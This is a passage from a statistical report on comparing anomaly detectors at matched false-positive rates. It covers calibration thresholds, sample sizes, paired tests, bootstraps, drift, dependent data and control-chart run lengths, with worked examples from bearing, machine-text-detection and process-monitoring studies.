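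With 500 negatives, the simple method lets 25 exceed the threshold, while the rule allows only 16. That safety margin lowers the average false-positive rate to about 3.4%, but in this simulation it would also lower the detection rate from about 64% to 57%.

The rule also gives a minimum number of calibration negatives. The strictest threshold available is the largest calibration score, which is too low only if all n scores miss the top share α. The probability of that is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the guarantee requires

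(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At δ = 5%, the minimum is 59 negatives for a 5% false-positive rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly 3/α.

At these minimum sizes, the average realised rate is only about a third of the nominal one. This can distort a comparison, though it may suit an operator. If one detector has 299 calibration negatives and another has 30,000, and both thresholds satisfy the rule for a 1% rate, the first will average a realised rate of about 0.33% and the second about 0.9%, so the first has a much stricter threshold. A fairer comparison would use the same calibration cases and the same rank for both detectors, with enough cases to bring their realised rates close together.

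### Extreme-value thresholds

A calibration set of 500 negatives can't provide a ranked score for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Extreme-value methods try to get around this by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst picks a fairly high score u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed u. If a share ζ of negatives scores above u, the threshold for a rate α is

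τ = u + (σ/ξ) × ((α/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1),

where σ is the scale of the excesses and ξ describes how heavy the tail is.

Suppose 5% of healthy recordings score above 60, and the fitted tail has σ = 4 and ξ = 0.1. The threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate is then about 79. If the true value of ξ is 0.3, the correct threshold is about 90, and using 79 gives a rate of about 0.26%. Very few calibration scores lie far enough out to distinguish the two tails, so the estimate of ξ can easily be wrong by that much.

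In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) compared target and achieved rates for thresholds of this kind. His detector modelled normal data as a mixture of normal distributions and gave high scores to improbable cases. In each of seven public datasets, he fitted the detector on 60% of the normal cases, set the thresholds using the scores of those same cases, and tested them on the remaining normal cases. He averaged the results over five random splits.

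| Dataset | Features | Achieved at a 1% target | Achieved at a 0.1% target | Detection at the 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% | 100% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% | 67% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% | 20% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% | 96% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% | 51% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% | 1% |

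At the 1% target, the first five datasets came close, but the rates for Satellite and Optdigits were about two and four times the target. At 0.1%, Satellite's rate was almost four times the target and Optdigits' was twelve times, while Mammography and Pendigits were about 60% over. The excess for Mammography and Pendigits amounts to only about three extra false alarms per split, so chance could explain part of it. KDD-http's rate was too low, at a tenth of the target.

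The Optdigits result shows how a wrong false-positive rate can make a detector look better than it is. A detection rate of 1% would be ten times better than random alarms if the false-positive rate were 0.1%, but it is no better than random at the achieved rate of 1.21%.

Asadi attributes the high rates on Satellite and Optdigits to the difficulty of modelling data with many features. Setting thresholds on training scores would produce the same pattern, because a model with more parameters fits its training cases more closely. A covariance matrix for 64 features has 2,080 distinct entries, and the Optdigits training sets had only about 3,000 cases. Repeating the test with separate calibration scores would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment didn't test target rates below 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, although extrapolation would be most useful at those rates.

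### A common threshold that did not give a common rate

The rates of 0.05% and 16.6% come from *Zero-Shot Detection of Elastic Transient Morphology Across Physical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, 2026), a study of worn bearings. The first version, from January 2026, claimed that a neural network trained on brief disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors could recognise bearing damage without further training. The reasoning was that both kinds of signal come from elastic waves in solid structures, so a network that had learned the shapes of one might respond to the other.

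The network was a frozen encoder (its weights stayed fixed) that turned each short window of vibration into a list of 1,280 numbers. Sánchez Andreu estimated the mean and covariance of these lists from early, supposedly healthy records of each bearing. A window's anomaly score was its Mahalanobis distance from that mean. He set the threshold at the 99.9% quantile of the reference scores, for a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%. For comparison, he repeated these steps with an encoder of the same design trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

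The main measure was the share of late-life windows above the threshold divided by the share of healthy windows above it. On a run with intermittent faults, this ratio was about 860 for the gravitational-wave encoder and about 2 for the ImageNet encoder. The first version treated the healthy share as 0.1% "by construction" and called the threshold's sampling variability negligible.

In August 2026, Sánchez Andreu published a second version that audited the first. The threshold came from the same 120 records as the mean and covariance. Those records held 3,720 windows, and exactly four exceeded the threshold every time. This 0.1% rate follows from the definition of a quantile, because the 99.9% quantile of any 3,720 distinct scores leaves about four above it. It therefore doesn't measure the false-positive rate on new windows.

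On held-out healthy windows, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.05% to 16.6% for the supposed gravitational-wave encoder and from 2.05% to 4.57% for the ImageNet encoder. The two encoders had therefore never run at a common rate, and Sánchez Andreu withdrew the claim that they had. The ratios of late-life to healthy alarm rates were also unreliable. With 16.6% of healthy windows above the threshold, the ratio couldn't exceed about 6 even if every late-life window raised an alarm.

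He then compared the methods at a matched observed false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The supposed gravitational-wave encoder could still separate some late-life stretches strongly, and in the extreme tail it could outperform both the ImageNet encoder and a baseline of ten classical vibration features. The unequal rates had inflated the first version's evidence, but the measured advantage on these stretches didn't disappear.

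The audit found that the encoder's outputs had the characteristic pattern of an untrained network, so training on gravitational-wave data can't explain how the detector separated the worn bearings. A network with random or nearly random weights, combined with Mahalanobis distance, seems to have been enough. Matching the false-positive rates made it possible to tell which detector found more faults, but explaining the difference required checking the weights.

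The surviving advantage also warrants caution because it concerns selected stretches of one bearing dataset. Sánchez Andreu says only a new, pre-registered study could show whether it generalises. The healthy baseline was defined as a fraction of each bearing's lifetime, which an operator wouldn't know until the bearing had failed. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher. He published scripts and derived tables for checking the calculations, but not the training data or the weights, so outsiders can't rerun the encoder.

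### When cases depend on each other

The Beta distribution and the order-statistic rule assume that negatives are independent draws from one distribution. The "on average" guarantee requires the slightly weaker condition that the calibration cases and the new negative are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Machine recordings usually break both conditions, because neighbouring windows resemble each other.

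Suppose a calibration set has 3,000 windows, in 100 blocks of 30 nearly identical ones. It is equivalent to only about 100 independent windows, far fewer than the roughly 3,000 that the earlier formula requires for a rate below 0.1% with 95% probability. The chance that none of the 100 blocks falls in the top 0.1% of negatives is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so even the strictest threshold, set at the highest calibration score, is probably too low. Its false-positive rate on new data averages about 1%, ten times the nominal rate.

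This applies to the bearing study, whose 3,720 windows overlapped and came from only 120 records. If each record counted as one independent case and the threshold were set at the highest of the 120 scores, we could say with 95% probability only that the false-positive rate is below about 2.5%.

According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), Oliveira and colleagues proved that thresholds from a simple split still work for many dependent processes, with a penalty added to the guaranteed error rate. Splitting by whole recording or machine is a practical precaution because it keeps near-copies of training windows out of the calibration set.

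### When normal behaviour changes

Drift is a change in the negatives. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which sets thresholds for robots from successful runs, lists changing surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors as causes. Its thresholds have a guaranteed false-alarm rate if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, but according to the paper, exchangeability doesn't strictly hold for robots in use. A larger calibration set wouldn't help, because it would only describe the old conditions more precisely.

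Low false-positive rates are especially sensitive to drift. Suppose scores among negatives are normally distributed and their mean rises by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate now gives about 22%, roughly double, while one set for 0.1% gives about 0.5%, nearly five times the intended rate. Two detectors may also respond differently to the same change, so rates that matched at calibration can diverge.

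One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that best resemble current conditions. Each calibration score counts w(x) times in the p-value instead of once, where w(x) is how many times as common that kind of case is now as in the calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe three limits. The method corrects for changes in how often each kind of normal case occurs, but not for changes in what counts as normal. It can't correct for kinds of cases that never appeared in the calibration set. And if the analyst has to estimate the weights, as is usual, the guarantee is no longer exact.

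*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives an example from the search for unknown particles. The researchers calibrated on events outside the region where a signal might appear, then checked the p-values of known background events inside it. The p-values were not uniform, so the two sets of background events were not exchangeable. Weighting corrected the mismatch. This check requires known negatives, which were available here because the dataset labelled the background events.

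*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) instead learns the weights, which is meant to keep the false-alarm rate correct as the signal changes over time.

An operator can also watch the alarm rate for signs that a threshold has stopped working. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1% on data sampled every ten seconds, or about one false alarm every three hours. If alarms become steadily more frequent than that, the normal data may have drifted.

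A conformal martingale turns this into a formal test. It starts at 1, and each new case multiplies it by a factor that is large when the p-value is small. In one version the factor is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the martingale by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If nothing has changed and the p-values meet the method's conditions, the martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that this bound doesn't automatically apply when all the p-values come from one fixed calibration set, because they share its errors. In their demonstration, the martingale rose because anomalies became more common, not because normal data had drifted. Either change can raise the martingale, so someone has to inspect the flagged cases before deciding whether to recalibrate.

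## How many cases does the comparison need?

Lower false-positive rates take more negatives to measure, and measuring a rate of 0.1% well takes tens of thousands. The number of anomalies limits how small a difference in detection rate a test can show. A few hundred may be enough to compare two detectors, provided both score the same anomalies.

### The smallest rate a test can measure

With n negatives, the observed false-positive rate can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026), a study of two proteins as signs of cancer, had ten healthy patients. It reports results at limits of zero, one and two false positives, or rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. Tied scores can rule out some of these rates, because patients with the same score cross the threshold together. One benchmark built from market data has 38 controls, so each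 false positive adds 2.6 percentage points to the rate.

A low observed rate on a small set is also weak evidence of the true rate. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% raises no false alarms in 37% of tests with 100 negatives.

The Clopper-Pearson interval shows which true rates are compatible with a count. For k false alarms among n negatives, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or more false alarms would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would have that probability. When there are no false alarms, people usually want only an upper bound, at 95% confidence. That is the rate p for which

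(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: no alarms in n cases means that the rate is probably below 3/n.

| Negatives | Upper bound after no false alarms | 95% interval at an observed 1% | 95% interval at an observed 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% | can't occur |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.05% to 0.18% |

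Biometrics researchers, who test systems such as fingerprint readers, also use a rule of 30. NIST (2015), the US standards institute, describes it as running enough trials to expect 30 errors. That takes 3,000 trials for a 1% error rate and 30,000 for 0.1%. With 30 errors, the observed rate is within about 30% of the true one at 90% confidence. Both rules appear in an annex on test size in BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), a biometric testing standard.

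The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that the evaluator chose the threshold without using the negatives being counted. *Standardization of enzyme-linked immunosorbent assays for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes an antibody test for which the researchers had to choose the threshold and count false positives on the same 100 negative samples. To limit the resulting bias, they considered only thresholds a whole number of standard deviations above the negatives' mean. They also planned to test more negatives until they could show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 1%. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 new negatives even if none of them tests positive.

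### The number of anomalies

The same interval applies to the detection rate. If a detector finds 80% of the anomalies, the 95% interval is 44% to 97% with 10 anomalies, 71% to 87% with 100, and 77% to 82% with 1,000. In *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors*, the test set had 12 malignant tumours. Finding 11 of them gives a detection rate of 91.7%, with an interval from 61.5% to 99.8%.

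Samples this small are common in medicine. *Sample size and precision of estimates in studies of depression screening* looked at 103 studies of screening questionnaires. The interval for the detection rate extended below 80% in 84 of them and stayed at or above 90% in only two. Some of those questionnaires may have been poor, but many of the studies were too small to show that a questionnaire was good even if it was.

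Faults can be just as scarce in industry. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, simulated factories where 0.5% of products were faulty. Their smallest training sets had about 1,000 products, five of them faulty. They divided each set into five parts for validation, so each part held one fault and the detection rate on it could only be 0% or 100%. They set thresholds by a target false-positive rate of 1%, which they considered much more reliable than a target for missed faults.

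### Two detectors on the same anomalies

Comparing two detectors takes fewer anomalies when both score the same ones. Many anomalies are easy enough for both detectors to find or hard enough for both to miss, and these don't affect the difference. If, out of m anomalies, the first detector alone finds b and the second alone finds c, the difference in detection rate is (b − c)/m. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance. If the detectors are equally good, each of the b + c anomalies is equally likely to have been found by either one.

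*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) presents a detector of machine-written text that builds on Binoculars, which compares how well two related language models predict a text. The new detector first normalises the text by replacing look-alike letters and deleting invisible characters that people use to evade detection. It then adds a small trained classifier for each section of a website, such as news, recipes or reviews. To compare it with other detectors, Cui and colleagues set each detector's threshold on 3,000 human-written documents for a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, and measured detection on 600 machine-written documents.

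NormDetect found 55.5% of the 600 machine-written documents and normalised Binoculars found 50.5%, a difference of 5 percentage points, or 30 documents. Of the 42 documents that only one of them found, NormDetect found 36 and normalised Binoculars found 6. 42 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about three times in a million.

An unpaired analysis would have missed this difference. Two separate sets of 600 documents with the same detection rates would give a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.6 to 10.6 points, which includes zero. The paired interval, calculated from the 36 and the 6, is about 2.9 to 7.1 points. Pairing also reduces the number of anomalies needed. If two detectors disagree on 7% of anomalies, as these did, an evaluator needs about 220 shared anomalies for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. With separate sets, each detector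 would need about 1,560. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same level of disagreement would take about 1,400 shared anomalies.

McNemar's test has little power when the detectors rarely disagree. If they disagree on only five anomalies, even a 5–0 split gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06. According to *Compbdt*, which presents a program for comparing diagnostic tests, other tests, such as the Wald test, do better in simulations when there are at most 100 cases and at most 10% have the disease.

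### When the thresholds are estimates

McNemar's test treats both thresholds as fixed, so it tests only which detector finds more anomalies at those two thresholds. Usually, though, we want to know which detector is better at a given false-positive rate, say 0.1%, and a different calibration set would have given different thresholds. If one detector's threshold happens to be too low, that detector finds extra anomalies throughout the test set, and adding more anomalies won't reveal the problem.

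For one detector with m test anomalies and n calibration negatives, the variance of the estimated detection rate D at a false-positive rate α is approximately

D(1 − D)/m + g² × α(1 − α)/n.

The first term comes from the sample of anomalies and the second from the threshold. The slope of the ROC curve at α, g, is the number of percentage points the detection rate gains for each extra percentage point of false positives. *Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data* (2012) defines this slope as the density of anomaly scores at the threshold divided by the density of negative scores there. At low false-positive rates, negatives are sparse near the threshold, so the slope is often steep.

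Detector 2 from the start of this report finds 60% of anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate. Under the equal-spread normal model, the slope of its ROC curve at that rate is about 14.5. With 500 anomalies and 1,000 calibration negatives, the first term gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points and the second gives 4.6. The 95% margin of error is therefore about ±10 points, but treating the threshold as fixed would give about ±4. Even with a million anomalies and the same 1,000 negatives, the margin would be about ±9. Some of this error can cancel when comparing two detectors, if the same negatives score high on both.

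A paired bootstrap can include the uncertainty in both thresholds:

1. Draw a new set of calibration negatives from the original one, with replacement, and a new set of anomalies in the same way. Each case keeps its scores from both detectors.
2. Set both thresholds again on the new negatives.
3. Calculate both detection rates on the new anomalies and take the difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

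The *pROC* software (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) rebuilds both ROC curves in every resample and reads off the detection rates at the chosen false-positive rate. Robin and colleagues recommend 10,000 resamples for a fair estimate of the second significant digit. In their example, a clinical score for 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage, the interval for the detection rate was 32.8% to 68.8% at a false-positive rate of 10%. At a fixed threshold of 4.5, it was narrower, 26.0% to 54.0%, but the false-positive rate then had its own interval, 1.1% to 11.0%. They warn against reporting the detection-rate interval at a fixed threshold without the interval for the false-positive rate.

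The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the resampled results around the original estimate, almost always had worse coverage than other versions in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). No version works well when the threshold depends on two or three extreme scores, because resampling can't produce a negative more extreme than those already in the set. A bootstrap that starts from finished scores also leaves out the variation from retraining the detector on different data.

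### What the theory guarantees

Ye and colleagues derived how many cases are enough to estimate the difference between two detectors at one false-positive rate. Their proof first limits the error in each threshold and then limits how much that error can change the detection rate. To be within ε of the true difference with probability 1 − δ, a sample in which a proportion π of cases are anomalies needs to have a size on the order of

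log(1/δ) / (π²ε²).

Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of cases needed. One simulation study set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 normal cases and repeated the comparison 1,500 times. Both the false-positive rate and the estimated difference between detectors varied less as the number of normal cases grew. With 10,000 normal cases, the difference varied half as much when anomalies made up 20% of the test cases as when they made up 1%.

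The formula is a poor guide to planning a particular test. It gives a sufficient sample size, not the smallest one, and is too conservative when anomalies are rare. Halving π quadruples the required sample in the formula, although doubling the sample would restore the original number of anomalies. The proof also assumes that the threshold never changes too abruptly with the false-positive rate. Normally distributed scores violate that assumption in the extreme tail, which is where the threshold lies at very low false-positive rates. A bootstrap or a simulation based on pilot data will usually give a more useful number.

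### Clusters

As with calibration, overlapping windows from one machine aren't independent test cases, and neither are several segments of one fault or two eyes of one patient. How much they reduce the effective sample size depends on the correlation ρ between cases in the same cluster. With k cases in every cluster, the variance of the observed rate is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases. If ten machines supply 100 healthy windows each and ρ is 0.2, the variance is 20.8 times as large, so the 1,000 windows are equivalent to only about 48 independent ones. If none of them raises an alarm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 6% on the false-positive rate, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent windows.

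An ordinary bootstrap makes the same mistake by drawing windows one at a time. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which deals with repeated tests on the same pigs, warns that the resulting intervals contain the true value less often than they should. The remedy is to draw whole clusters. Each time a machine is drawn, all its windows are included, so a machine drawn twice has all its windows counted twice. Fault events and their segments are treated the same way. This method needs a reasonable number of clusters, since five machines allow only 126 different resamples.

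Shuai (2026), in *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection*, tested systems meant to pick out handshakes and falls in 520 short recordings of 47 people. For one system, he resampled the people used for calibration 1,000 times, each time resetting the thresholds for a nominal 10% false-positive rate and leaving the test scores unchanged. The middle 90% of the resulting false-positive rates on the test ranged from 6.2% to 12.4%.

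Shuai also compared this system with a smaller version. The larger one found 89 of 132 target actions and the smaller one 78, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. After he resampled whole participants and adjusted for making 12 comparisons, the interval was −0.8 to 19.0 points. The 520 recordings came from 47 people, too few to settle which version was better.

### A 0.1% threshold set on 3,000 documents

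The NormDetect comparison had only 3,000 calibration documents, so each 0.1% threshold depended on about three of them. For a threshold at the third-highest score, the middle 90% of realised rates runs from 0.03% to 0.21% under the Beta distribution given earlier. The realised rate has about a 6% chance of being more than double the nominal one.

Even the position of the threshold between two neighbouring human scores can change the detection rate. Cui and colleagues ran a version of NormDetect that ranked documents exactly as normalised Binoculars did. It detected 49.3% of the machine-written documents, while normalised Binoculars detected 50.5%, because the threshold search stopped at a slightly different place.

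The reported 95% interval for NormDetect's 5-point gain over normalised Binoculars is 2.98 to 7.15 points. This is nearly the same as the paired calculation above with fixed thresholds, because the bootstrap resampled only the machine-written documents and so also kept the thresholds fixed. It did account for clusters by drawing whole source articles (574 articles for the 600 documents). Two further runs with new calibration and test sets are a better check on the thresholds. Their gains were 3.2 and 4.7 points and both intervals excluded zero, so the advantage seems real. NormDetect's 2.3-point lead over another variant of Binoculars is much less certain. That interval starts at 0.33 points, so allowing for variation in the thresholds could easily extend it below zero.

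The comparison with Fast-DetectGPT shows how much a drifting threshold can distort a ranking. Cui and colleagues checked each detector's false positives on another 7,521 human-written documents.

| Detector | Human documents flagged | Machine-written documents found |
|---|---|---|
| NormDetect | 8 (0.11%) | 55.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 21 (0.28%) | 60.3% |
| NormDetect, threshold moved | 21 (0.28%) | 61.2% |

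At the thresholds set during calibration, Fast-DetectGPT appears almost 5 points better than NormDetect. When Cui and colleagues lowered NormDetect's threshold until it flagged 21 human documents, the same number as Fast-DetectGPT, NormDetect was 0.8 points ahead, and the interval for the difference included zero. They describe this as a diagnostic because they chose the new threshold on the evaluation data.

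Bad luck in calibration may partly explain Fast-DetectGPT's 21 flags. A threshold set at the third-highest of 3,000 scores will flag 21 or more of 7,521 new documents about 2% of the time, even if the new documents come from the same distribution as the calibration documents. The paper's main comparison has 18 detectors, so one such result would not be surprising.

Cui and colleagues also set thresholds directly on the 7,521 documents, at false-positive rates from 0.05% to 1%. NormDetect's lead over Fast-DetectGPT was largest at the strictest rate, at 11 points. But a rate of 0.05% allows only three false alarms in 7,521 documents, so this lead depends on a few human texts.

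### A bound for every section

An overall false-positive rate of 0.1% could hide a much higher rate for some groups, such as poets. Cui and colleagues therefore required the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound to be at most 1%, both overall and in each of the site's eight sections. Seven sections had 1,000 human documents each, but the reviews section had only 521.

| False alarms | Upper bound with 1,000 documents | Upper bound with 521 documents |
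|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.57% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.91% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 1.20% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 1.48% |
| 4 | 0.91% | 1.75% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 2.01% |

A detector could therefore pass with four false alarms in any other section, but it failed if it raised two in reviews. RADAR, a trained detector, flagged two of the 7,521 human documents, the fewest of any detector in the main comparison. According to the paper's appendix, both were reviews, so RADAR failed with an observed rate of 0.38% in that section. NormDetect passed with four false alarms among the Reddit posts, a higher rate of 0.40%.

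RADAR's failure made little difference to the comparison, because RADAR found only 0.3% of the machine-written documents. DeBERTa-v3, a language model that Cui and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, failed the same rule, and this mattered much more. It found 82.8% of the machine-written documents and flagged seven human ones, one fewer than NormDetect. It failed only the reviews section, where it flagged two of the seven. With one fewer flagged review, it would have passed, and NormDetect would no longer have had the highest detection rate among the detectors that met the rule.

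The rule protects writers because a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% in a section has less than a 5% chance of passing there. But a failure can mean either that the detector flags too many people or that the section has too few documents to tell. DivEye, another trained detector, flagged eight of 1,000 recipes, where a rate of 0.1% would give about one, so it almost certainly does flag too many recipes. Two flags in 521 reviews, however, are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%. A detector with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would fail in reviews about 10% of the time, compared with 0.4% in a section of 1,000 documents. In a section with fewer than 299 documents, every detector would fail, even one with no false alarms.

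Some studies leave out small groups. *Comparative evaluation of multimarker algorithms for early-stage HCC detection*, on blood tests for liver cancer, did no subgroup analysis of disease groups with fewer than ten cases. That avoids drawing conclusions from a few patients, but it leaves the test's performance in those groups unknown. For a rule like Cui and colleagues', the simplest solution is to collect about 1,000 negatives in every group. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can report a group such as the reviews section as undecided when its interval includes both the nominal rate and the limit.

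## What has to be agreed before the test?

Two evaluators can compare detectors at a false-positive rate of 1% and still rank them differently. One might count false alarms per window and the other per machine, or one might try fifty settings of a favourite detector and only one setting of each of the others. An equal-false-positive contract is a set of rules, written before the test, that requires every detector to be compared at the same false-positive rate, measured in the same way.

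Suppose a factory wants to choose between several vibration monitors for its 200 pumps. Its contract might look like this:

| Term | What the factory agrees | Dispute this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target rate and its reason | 5% of healthy pumps a day, because the crew can inspect ten | Whether a losing detector would have won at a more suitable rate |
| Negatives | Every pump-day without a fault, including start-ups | Whether to leave out cases that made a detector look bad |
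| Unit counted | One pump for one day | Whether "5%" means 5% of windows, days or pumps |
| One alarm | Three windows in a row above the threshold, counted once a day | Whether a burst of 30 alarms is one mistake or 30 |
| Settings | A list for each detector, written in advance | Whether one detector got more tuning than another |
| Calibration data | January to June for thresholds, July to December for the test | Whether anyone fitted a threshold to the test cases |
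| Silent detectors | Scored as finding nothing, and listed separately if they lacked the data to run | Whether a detector with no false alarms has passed |

The choice of negatives can favour one detector over another. Suppose the test has 4,000 healthy pump-days, 200 of them with a start-up, and two detectors each flag 100 of the 4,000, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. One flags only start-up days, while the other flags healthy days at random. If someone drops the start-up days after seeing the results, the first detector's rate falls to zero and the second's stays at about 2.5%.

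The lists of settings can differ in length, since some detectors have more to adjust than others. But each list should include settings that come close to the target false-positive rate and suit the kind of fault the factory cares about. The contract should also state whether a threshold may change during the test, because a monitor that resets its threshold from each pump's latest readings uses information that a fixed-threshold monitor doesn't use.

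A detector may raise no alarms because its threshold is too strict or because it needs a longer stretch of data than the test provides. In the first case, its detection rate is 0% and it belongs at the bottom of the ranking. In the second, the test hasn't measured its performance.

### Windows, days and machines

The unit matters because a case with many windows has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each window has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a unit has 100 independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm in the unit is

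1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

With 1,000 windows, it is 63%. Working backwards, a limit of 5% per 100-window unit allows a rate of only about 0.05% per window.

Real windows are seldom independent, so the per-day false-positive rate has to be counted directly rather than converted from the per-window rate. Suppose two monitors are tested on 100 healthy pump-days of 100 windows each, and each monitor raises 10 false alarms. The first raises all 10 on one day, and the second raises them on 10 different days. Both have a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window, but the first has a rate of 1% per day and the second 10%. If an engineer makes one visit for each day with an alarm, the second monitor causes ten times as many wasted visits.

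The same thing happens with control charts, which factories and hospitals use to monitor processes. The most common chart raises an alarm when a measurement falls more than three standard deviations from the mean, which happens for 0.27% of healthy measurements if the data are normally distributed. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* warns that this rule gives more false alarms as a chart gets longer. If the measurements are independent, about 6% of healthy charts with 24 points would have at least one false alarm, as would about 24% of those with 100 points.

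The detection rate needs a unit too. Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2025), in *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors*, count false positives per data point but count an attack as detected if the detector flags any data point in it. This suits an operator, who can respond after the first alarm. But as with point adjustment, a detector that raised alarms at random would catch many of the longer attacks. One solution is to cut normal traffic into stretches as long as a typical attack and also report how many of them contain an alarm.

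### Equal time to a false alarm

Engineers have long compared control charts at the same average run length to a false alarm, which is the average number of measurements from a healthy process until the chart raises an alarm. If the measurements are independent and each has a 0.0027 chance of a false alarm, the average is 1/0.0027, or about 370. Individual waits vary widely, and half of first false alarms come within about 256 measurements.

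Like any target rate, 370 measurements between false alarms should be chosen for a reason. According to a process-control lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, there is "nothing magic" about three standard deviations. If false alarms are expensive and bad parts are cheap, a factory might prefer a tenth as many false alarms. It would then set the limits at roughly 3.6 standard deviations and get a false alarm about every 3,700 measurements.

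Average run length is especially useful for detectors that accumulate evidence. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up how strongly each measurement favours a fault over normal operation, returns to zero whenever the total goes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The total starts at zero, so a false alarm is less likely on the first few measurements than later. The chart therefore has no single false-positive rate per measurement to match, but it does have a definite average time to a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) uses "false-alarm rate" in a third sense, to mean the reciprocal of this average.

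Almost any chart will eventually raise an alarm if a fault lasts, so the detection rate is of little use for comparing charts on such faults. A comparison at equal run length therefore also has to report the detection delay, which is the time from the start of the fault to the alarm.

Fewer false alarms mean longer delays, but the cost can be modest. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review a theoretical limit for independent measurements. When the average run length γ is long, the shortest achievable delay is about

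ln(γ) / I,

where I measures how different the faulty measurements are from the healthy ones. For normally distributed measurements whose mean shifts by half a standard deviation, I is 0.125. Making false alarms ten times rarer then adds about 18 measurements to the delay.

The ranking by delay can depend on when the fault starts. Halme and Koivunen simulated that half-standard-deviation shift with four procedures, each set to an average run length of 1,000. All four were slowest to detect a shift at the beginning, where CUSUM had the shortest delay. For later shifts, the other three (the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure and two Bayesian tests) were faster than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that at a fixed run length, no procedure has the shortest expected delay for every possible starting time.

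It is easy to flatter a detector by choosing when the fault starts. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (Knoth, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) reviews dozens of new control charts, many of which give old measurements more weight than recent ones. Published comparisons usually matched the average run length correctly but started the fault at the first measurement. A chart that relies on old data does well in that test because there is no earlier healthy data to dilute the fault. It can be much slower to detect a fault that follows a long healthy period, which is the more realistic case.

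Some comparisons also gave the older chart a poor setting. CUSUM has a reference value, k, and works best for shifts of 2k standard deviations. The inventors of one mixed chart compared it with a CUSUM at k = 0.5, which is best for a shift of one standard deviation, and found their own chart faster for small shifts. Knoth and colleagues kept the average run length at 170 for both charts but used values of k suited to smaller shifts, such as k = 0.19. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the mixed chart was then slightly faster only if the fault began within the first five measurements. For faults that began after a long healthy period, CUSUM was at least as fast for every shift size. The original comparison favoured the new chart even though it matched the false alarms, so a contract needs a term about settings.

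If the test will report delay, the contract should therefore state when faults begin. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) distinguishes the "zero-state" run length, for faults present from the start, from the "steady-state" run length, for faults that begin late. Reporting the steady-state run length also reveals charts with a head start, meaning they start partway towards an alarm. According to *Another look at synthetic-type control charts* (2021), critics proposed using this measure for that reason as early as 2002.

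The contract should also cover faults that a detector misses. Suppose one detector finds nine attacks after 10 seconds each and a tenth after 200 seconds, for an average delay of 29 seconds. Another finds the same nine just as fast but misses the tenth, so its average over detected attacks is only 10 seconds. Puccetti and Ceccarelli also average the delay over detected attacks, but they report it with the share of attacks detected.

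### An exact rate, an upper limit or a band

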